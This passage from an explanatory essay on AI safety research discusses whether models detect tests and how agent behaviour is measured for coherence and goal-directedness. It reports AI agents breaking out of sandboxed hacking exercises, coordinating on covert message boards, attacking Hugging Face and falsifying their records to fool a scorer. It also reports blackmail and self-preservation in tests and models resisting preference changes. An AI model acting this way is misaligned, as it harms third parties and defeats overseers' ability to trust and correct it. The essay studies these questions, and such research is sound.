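Summerfield and colleagues doubt some of the evidence that models can tell when they are being tested. In one experiment, models read records of conversations and identified which came from tests more accurately than chance. But a model that can do this may not be able to detect that it is being tested itself, just as a program can sort photographs into indoor and outdoor scenes without being able to tell whether its own computer is indoors.

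More recent models do comment on their situation, though. Gemini often wrote that the shutdown warning might be a trick. In the later blackmail runs, Claude Opus 4.5 wrote most of the time that it was probably in a test, which makes its perfect record less impressive.

Whether a model thinks a situation is real can distort test results in either direction. Suppose a model recognises 80% of tests and behaves perfectly in those, but misbehaves 10% of the time when it thinks the situation is real. Its testers will see misbehaviour in 2% of tests, when the rate in real use is 10%. Suppose another model takes 80% of tests for games, breaks the rules in half of those, and never misbehaves otherwise. Its testers will see misbehaviour in 40% of tests, although the model would do no harm in real work unless it mistook that for a game too.

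Researchers have tried telling models that they are in a test. In the self-preservation experiment, this lowered the self-preservation rate of the reasoning version of Qwen3-30B from 33.2% to 19.7%, but the rate varied so much between repeated runs that the drop could be chance. The rate for the non-reasoning version rose slightly. Models in the blackmail scenarios behaved only a little better after reading that it was a test, and still showed a lot of harmful behaviour. A model that misbehaves after being told it is in a test might be dangerous, or it might just be playing along. Some researchers have reduced models' awareness of being tested by changing the models' internal activity, which could make the results easier to interpret. Otherwise, we have to look at how agents behave outside scenarios written to tempt them.

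### What OpenAI's agents were after

The Hugging Face breach of July 2026 comes closer to that, though it also began in a test. OpenAI had given tens of thousands of agents a set of hacking exercises, with each agent in its own sealed environment. About 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face. Two staff members from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' records. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration in the OpenAI* (2026) reports what they found.

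METR thinks that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly because they hoped to learn how the scoring program worked, so that they could fool it. Early coverage, such as an article in The Decoder, said instead that they had broken in to steal solutions to the exercises. The exercises' makers estimate that 30% to 40% of them are impossible to solve by the permitted method, and many of the agents had worked out that theirs was one of these. Within hours they had also found a way to produce the right answers without solving anything, but they believed that the scoring program would check how they had got the answers and fail them for cheating.

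They were mistaken, because OpenAI wasn't running any such check. An agent could have got full marks by handing in the answer it already had.

The behaviour fits an agent that wants to pass its exercise, or to get a high score, and treats everything in its way as an obstacle. It doesn't look like a desire to dominate anyone. It doesn't look like a wish to survive either, since some agents deliberately ended their own runs to send information back to the others. An agent that wanted to help its users would presumably have reported that its exercise was impossible. Power is useful to agents that only want to pass, and these acquired a great deal of it, including control over parts of another company's computers. One of the main coordinators apparently lost interest in the attack once it found no link between Hugging Face and the exercises, though its record ends soon afterwards, so it may just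 have stopped running.

Some agents risked failing their own exercises to help the group, so wanting a high score for themselves doesn't fully explain their behavior. One described this in its reasoning as altruistic. Many of these agents had less to lose than it seems, because they thought they had already ruined their chances by looking at an answer they shouldn't have seen. Other agents used this belief to persuade them to help. But METR also found a general inclination to help fellow agents. OpenAI had trained agents to cooperate in some situations, which may explain this inclination.

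The incident also bears on the argument between Nanda and Habryka. The instructions said that agents must use only the permitted method and would fail if they used any other. The agents discussed this rule at length and still put enormous effort into getting round it. So a clear instruction isn't always enough to keep agents within bounds, at least when it reads like a scoring rule. Nanda could fairly answer that nobody had told the agents that staying within bounds mattered more than passing. That kind of instruction worked in DeepMind's test.

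Habryka's point about rediscovery also looks stronger. On 6 July OpenAI replaced the system that earlier agents had used to communicate, which erased all their messages. It started new runs the next day, and by the evening of 8 July the new agents had set up their own message boards without needing to inherit a plan. Training may have helped, however, because OpenAI says agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May.

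Greenblatt (2026), the investigator from Redwood Research, writes in his summary of the report that the agents only rarely seemed to be trying to deceive people. They worked on ways to falsify the records of their own actions, and at least 7% of the records METR studied contained small falsifications, but their stated aim was to fool the scoring program. This is only partly comforting, because an agent that falsifies its records to fool a program may also deceive the people who rely on them to find out what it did.

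These findings depend heavily on the agents' written reasoning, which doesn't always reveal why a model acts. The three investigators also had far too much of it to read themselves, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, to analyse about 1,300 records, although copies of the model made up roughly 5% of the agents involved. METR found that the model often adopted the point of view of the agents it was reading about, and couldn't rule out that it had deliberately misled the investigators, though they saw no sign of this. Under the agreement with OpenAI, they did not investigate how training had produced the behaviour or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

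According to The Decoder, METR wants companies to investigate the motives behind their most serious incidents and how those motives arose. Anthropic has reported similar cases of agents getting out of their test environments to cheat, and METR has documented dozens of other incidents across the major AI companies.

Of 533 agents at OpenAI that were already using the message board when the attack began, more than 90% soon joined in, even though they recognised that it was unethical and outside their task. But at least one agent concluded that the attack was malicious and refused to take part. About 95% of the agents involved were copies of a single research model.

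## Do AI systems have consistent aims, and does capability make them more consistent?

At least one of OpenAI's agents refused to join the attack on Hugging Face, although nearly all the agents involved were copies of one model. How often copies of a model act differently matters because a lasting bid for control needs an aim that stays the same across steps and occasions. If a plan works only when 50 sessions in a row all serve it, a model that keeps to its aim in 95% of sessions has about an 8% chance of succeeding, while one that keeps to its aim in 99.9% of sessions has about a 95% chance.

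Some plans depend less on consistency. If 1,000 copies of a system each push towards control 60% of the time and away from it 40% of the time, about 200 more copies will be pushing towards it than away from it at any given moment. Plenty of harm also requires no lasting aim, as Knight Capital's defective trading code showed. An AI system that is too inconsistent to carry out a long plot may therefore still be dangerous to put in charge of a power station.

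### Money pumps

Omohundro's traveller, whose preferences between cities ran in a circle, was caught in what philosophers call a money pump. This is a series of trades that an agent accepts one by one, although together they leave it worse off. Some AI safety researchers have argued from cases like this that capable agents will be consistent.

The argument relies on a theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in the 1940s. They showed that if an agent's preferences between gambles meet four conditions, its choices maximise the expected value of some utility function. The preferences must be transitive, so an agent that prefers A to B and B to C must also prefer A to C. They must also be complete, which means that for any two options the agent either prefers one or is exactly indifferent. The other two conditions concern how preferences carry over to gambles. According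 to the argument, a clever trader can lead an agent that breaks any of these conditions into a sure loss. A capable agent will avoid sure losses, so it will come to act as if it were maximising expected utility.

The philosopher Elliott Thornley denies that any theorem shows this. In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), he focuses on completeness. Suppose Maria could be a vet or play in an orchestra, and she prefers neither. She isn't indifferent either, because then an extra £500 a year would make her prefer the vet's job, and it doesn't. A trader might get her to swap the better-paid vet's job for the orchestra, and then the orchestra for the vet's job without the £500. She objects to neither swap, but together they leave her £500 a year worse off. Thornley replies that an agent like Maria can avoid this by never taking an option worse than one it has already turned down. Maria would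 then refuse the second swap. The trader would gain nothing, but her preferences would still be incomplete, so no utility function could represent them.

The rule requires Maria to remember what she gave up, which a chatbot can't do if it starts each conversation with no memory of earlier ones. But the rule still shows that an agent can avoid this kind of exploitation without being an expected-utility maximiser. Adam Bales, another philosopher, also concludes in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* (2023) that the argument fails, though he thinks we can learn something about how to model advanced AI from how it fails.

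Even if the argument worked, it would show only that an agent acts as if it maximises utility. That is a weak conclusion, because the traveller going in circles also maximises her utility if she likes trains. It is also unclear who suffers the loss when the agent is a language model. If each conversation has its own agent, as Goldstein and Levinstein suggest, a money pump that works across conversations takes nothing from any one agent. The company bears the loss, and it may train the fault away. Such training seems more likely to produce consistency than an agent noticing its own losses, but it removes only the faults that hurt the company.

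### What models say they prefer

Whether or not capable agents *must* be consistent, researchers can check whether more capable models are. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, gave 23 language models pairs of outcomes from a list of 500 and asked which they would prefer. The outcomes ranged from receiving a pet parrot to AIs gaining the legal right to own property. The researchers repeated each question and put the two options in both orders. Then they looked for a set of utilities that would explain the answers. In their model, an outcome's utility varies a little each time, around an average *μ* and with variance *σ*², so that

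P(*x* preferred to *y*) = Φ((*μ*<sub>x</sub> − *μ*<sub>y</sub>) / √(*σ*<sub>x</sub>² + *σ*<sub>y</sub>²))

where Φ, the cumulative normal distribution, turns the difference into a probability. If the parrot averages 1 and a new mug averages 0, and each has a variance of 0.5, the model should choose the parrot about 84% of the time.

Such utilities predicted the answers of larger language models better, and larger models had fewer circular preferences. A model that chose between each pair of outcomes by tossing a coin would have circular preferences in 25% of sets of three outcomes, while the largest models had them in less than 1%. Even so, 1% of the possible sets of three from 500 outcomes is about 207,000 circular preferences, each of which could be exploited as a money pump. Larger models also came closer to valuing gambles at their expected utility, and to valuing intermediate situations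 by where they were likely to lead.

This is considerably more consistent behaviour than Chalmers requires before we can interpret a system. Most of it, however, consists of answering "A" or "B" on a questionnaire. When Mazeika and colleagues asked open questions, such as which painting the model would save from a museum fire, the largest models named the option they had rated highest a little over 60% of the time. The utilities clearly have some influence on these answers, but they leave much unexplained.

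The preferences don't look much like a dominance drive. The researchers scored outcomes by how much power they would give an AI, and larger models strongly disfavoured power that depends on coercion, although some capable models were exceptions. Models of all sizes moderately favoured power without coercion. Larger models were also more opposed to having their preferences reversed, which fits Gallow's prediction that an agent will usually favour keeping its present desires. Mazeika and colleagues say this doesn't show that today's models actively resist such changes.

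GPT-4o's rankings barely changed when the researchers translated the questions, added typing errors or placed the questions inside long software logs. In the shutdown tests, by contrast, models behaved differently depending on where an instruction appeared. The two findings are compatible, because moving an instruction can change how much authority it seems to have, while a typing error doesn't. Still, consistent answers to a questionnaire don't guarantee that a model will behave consistently.

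GPT-4o sometimes answered "A" whatever order the options came in, for instance when choosing between a car and $3,000. It chose the money at $10,000 and the car at $1,000, so Mazeika and colleagues interpret "always A" as a sign of indifference. It could equally be a gap in the model's preferences, like Maria's. To tell the two apart, someone would have to offer $3,001. If GPT-4o were exactly indifferent, the extra dollar should make it choose the money. If it still answered "A" in both orders, its preferences would be incomplete in the way Thornley describes.

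### How steadily a system pursues a goal

A questionnaire shows what a model ranks highly, but not whether the model pursues any goal. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) proposes a measure of this based on Dennett's intentional stance. The measure is how much better we can predict a system's behaviour by assuming that it pursues a given goal, with whatever level of competence fits best, than by assuming that it acts at random.

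Their example is a mouse that has cheese on its left or its right. If it goes towards the cheese 80% of the time, someone who knows this predicts its moves with an average log-probability of −0.50. Someone who treats the moves as coin tosses gets −0.69. The mouse's goal-directedness is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always finds the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum, and one that wanders at random scores 0. (A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, since that is just as unlikely to be an accident.)

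MacDermott and colleagues also prove that if an agent can affect next week only through the state of things tomorrow, it must appear at least as goal-directed about tomorrow as about next week. An observer can therefore find evidence of a long plan before it finishes, although the evidence won't show whether tomorrow's state is the agent's final goal or a step towards something else.

The score depends on which outcomes the observer chooses to measure, and may be misleadingly low if the agent is working towards something else. Applying the measure to a language model's own text would be pointless, because any system that always gives the same output in the same situation counts as perfectly goal-directed towards producing that output. The score can also change with the agent's circumstances, which is a serious limitation if the worry is how it will behave in new situations.

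A clumsy mouse that longs for cheese will also get a low score. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, try to separate effort from ability. They first test a model on the parts of a task, to find out what it can do, and then see how much of that ability it uses on the whole task:

goal-directedness = (actual score − random score) / (score with full use of its abilities − random score)

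In one task, a model has to build the tallest tower it can from two of several blocks. Each measurement it takes is slightly off, so it should measure each block several times. Suppose random choices give towers averaging 15 cm, and the model should be able to reach 17 cm given how well it can measure. If its towers average 16 cm, its goal-directedness is 0.5, because it achieved half the improvement it was capable of.

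Most of the models that Everitt and colleagues tested scored below 1, often because they took too few measurements. They measured a block less carefully when it was the first step of a larger task than when it was the whole task. A model that tried hard on one task tended to try hard on others, and encouragement helped only somewhat. This looks more like slacking than the single-mindedness of Omohundro's chess robot. But the researchers ran these tests in March and April 2025 and left out reasoning models, which kept inventing the results of their own actions, so we can't infer much about the agents of 2026. The tests also measured effort towards a goal that somebody else had set, so they don't show whether a model has any goals of its own.

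Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, doubt that anyone can measure goal-directedness objectively. A mouse looking for cheese may want any cheese, a particular piece, or just to stop being hungry, and it is unclear whether legally owning the cheese would satisfy it. If there is no cheese, wandering about is as good a way of looking for it as any other. They argue that a goal-directedness score measures only how well a formal model fits the system, and that the fit depends on how the researcher set up the model.

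No score picks out the one true description of a goal, but for some practical purposes we don't need one. An engineer who wants to know whether an agent will keep trying to get a password can block the first route, then the second, and count how often it looks for a third. She doesn't have to decide whether it wants the password, the files behind it or the end of its task. But she can't rule out that the agent is behaving well only because that serves some other goal. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) points out that success at a task becomes weaker evidence of good goals as systems become more capable, because a system with bad goals may find it useful to be helpful.

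### The hot mess

In 2023 the AI researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein proposed that more intelligent things are usually less consistent. He asked four people to list 60 machine-learning models, animals, famous humans and institutions. A second group ranked the list by intelligence, and a third ranked it by how well a single, self-consistent set of goals explained each entry's behaviour. Entries ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less consistent.

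The survey was tiny, and critics say its question about coherence conflated having a single aim with pursuing aims efficiently. A thermostat has one simple goal and a large company has hundreds, so the thermostat is more coherent in the first sense. But a company can pursue hundreds of aims efficiently, without its departments undoing each other's work. A clever agent with complicated goals could be coherent in this second sense and still rank low in the survey.

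Sohl-Dickstein then joined Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) in looking for the same pattern in AI systems. Their paper, *The Hot Mess of AI*, examined whether models fail by consistently pursuing the wrong thing or by doing something different each time. They tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family of models on science and general-knowledge questions, software repair tasks, and questions about safety, such as whether the model would object to being disconnected. They usually ran each model at least 30 times on each question.

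They split a model's error into two parts. A bathroom scale that always adds two kilos has *bias*, while one that is right on average but gives a different weight every morning has *variance*. The two parts add up:

error = bias² + variance

Error-incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance:

error-incoherence = variance / error

A score of 0 means a model makes the same mistake every time, and a score near 1 means its mistakes come almost entirely from variation between attempts.

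Their most reliable finding was that error-incoherence rose as models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Models reason for longer on harder questions, which could account for this. So Hägele and colleagues also compared attempts at the same question, and found that error-incoherence was higher in the longer attempts, though these were about as accurate as the shorter ones. Setting a larger reasoning budget reduced error-incoherence in most models, but this effect was much weaker.

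The results for larger models were mixed. The larger Qwen3 models' errors were less incoherent than the smaller models' on easy questions but somewhat more incoherent on the hardest ones, though that latter trend was noisy. The researchers also trained small networks to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As the networks got larger, their bias fell much faster than their variance. Hägele and colleagues take this to suggest that such networks learn what to aim for before they learn to reach it reliably.

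In their blog post, Hägele and colleagues conclude that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a goal the AI wasn't trained to have. They imagine an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry, causing a meltdown. In one of their transcripts, Claude Sonnet 4 was asked repeatedly about being disconnected and switched between two answers on almost every attempt. The researchers chose this example because it was among the most variable, but the switching is hard to reconcile with a settled wish to survive.

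### Why a nearly perfect model can score 0.99

The measure captures less than its name suggests. We can see this with a four-option question where A is correct. The Brier score, one of the formulas Hägele and colleagues used, represents each answer as a list of four numbers, with 1 for the chosen option and 0 for the rest. The error is the squared distance from the correct list, so a right answer has an error of 0 and any wrong answer has an error of 2. The bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the correct one.

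| How the model answers | Error | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always B | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| A, B, C and D equally often | 1.5 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| A 80% of the time, B 20% | 0.4 | 0.08 | 0.32 | 0.8 |

In the last row, the average answer is 0.8 for A and 0.2 for B. Both differ from the correct values by 0.2, so the squared bias is 0.04 + 0.04 = 0.08, and the remaining 0.32 of the error is variance.

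The model that guesses is the least coherent of the three in the ordinary sense of the word, but by this measure the least coherent is the one that is usually right and makes the same mistake whenever it is wrong. When a model's wrong answers are all the same, its error-incoherence equals the proportion of answers it gets right, so improving from 80% to 99% accuracy raises its score from 0.8 to 0.99.

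Soon after the study appeared, critics pointed out that a superhuman system with a tiny variance and an even tinier bias would count as extremely incoherent, even though it almost always achieved exactly what it aimed at. Hägele and colleagues have since revised their blog post to stress that they are describing the make-up of a model's errors, not how often it errs. The later version of their paper uses the term "error-incoherence" for the same reason.

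The arithmetic doesn't account for the finding about long reasoning, though. The models were less accurate on the questions that took them longest, and their error-incoherence was higher there, which is the reverse of the one-mistake case. Some critics think this result is obvious, because harder problems cause more blunders but give a model no new reason to pursue a bad goal. Another critic questions the comparison between attempts at the same question. Perhaps only one answer has a short argument in its favour, while several have long ones. Quick attempts would then agree and slow ones would differ, whoever was answering.

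A more basic objection is that bias doesn't have to come from pursuing a goal. If a model always gives the same wrong answer to a chemistry question, that's probably because it believes something false about chemistry, not because it *wants* to give the wrong answer. The smallest networks in the optimisation experiment also missed their target because they couldn't do any better. Most of the study therefore compares two kinds of incompetence, and provides little evidence about whether models pursue goals their developers didn't intend.

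Hägele and colleagues can answer that a deceptive agent would show up as bias if the test gave it an opportunity to keep bringing about the same unwanted outcome. But an agent that behaves well until it has a real chance of taking control will look just like an honest one on a chemistry quiz. The researchers acknowledge that their method requires a known correct answer, so it can't reliably measure open-ended or hidden goals. They also worry that if developers reward the wrong thing, capable models will pursue it consistently.

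If AI systems became highly skilled before their goals had settled on what developers intended, we would expect them to pursue the wrong thing skilfully, like the CoinRun agent that repeatedly ran to the end of the level and ignored the coin. One defence of the study is that scattered errors are some evidence against this picture. That seems right, but the evidence is weak because it comes mostly from quizzes and software repairs, which offer few chances to detect a wrong goal.

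Hägele and colleagues also argue that only a tiny fraction of possible systems steadily optimise one thing, so we shouldn't expect to get one that does without considerable effort. Critics reply that systems that write grammatical English are just as rare, yet developers routinely build them. Developers are now putting considerable effort into building agents that keep working toward a goal.

Averaging several answers can also reduce inconsistency. When the researchers did this with o4-mini's answers to the same question, the variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers, while the bias stayed the same. For the model in the last row of the table, averaging 16 answers would cut the variance from 0.32 to 0.02 and leave the squared bias at 0.08, so the error-incoherence would fall from 0.8 to 0.2. Hägele and colleagues note that this is often impractical for agents, because an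 action in the world usually can't be undone and tried again. But agents that consult each other before they act, as those on OpenAI's message board did, might cancel out some of their individual differences and keep the tendencies they share.

### Longer jobs

Agents are getting better at long tasks, which is evidence of a different kind of consistency, within a single job. METR measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for a task that the model has a 50% chance of completing. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gave 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. A correction in March 2026 lowered the figures for recent models by up to 20%. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview had reached at least 16 hours by May 2026. METR's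 current tasks can't reliably measure horizons longer than that.

If an agent is equally likely to fail irretrievably in every hour of work, a horizon of 214 minutes implies a risk of about 18% an hour, and a horizon of 16 hours implies about 4%. Some of the improvement must come from better skills, such as writing fewer bugs. But some probably comes from sticking to the goal more steadily, because an agent can't finish a two-day job if it forgets its goal.

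This is consistent with the hot mess study, because a model can fail less often while its remaining failures become more varied. But it weakens the comforting reading of that study, that AI systems will be too incoherent to carry out a long plan. On tasks that take a person several hours, the best systems already succeed about half the time.

But the user supplies the objective for those plans, and the agent can refer back to it throughout the job. An aim that came from training would need no such reminder, since every copy of the model would start with it. We can't tell whether a model has such an aim from how long it can work on a task that a user gave it.
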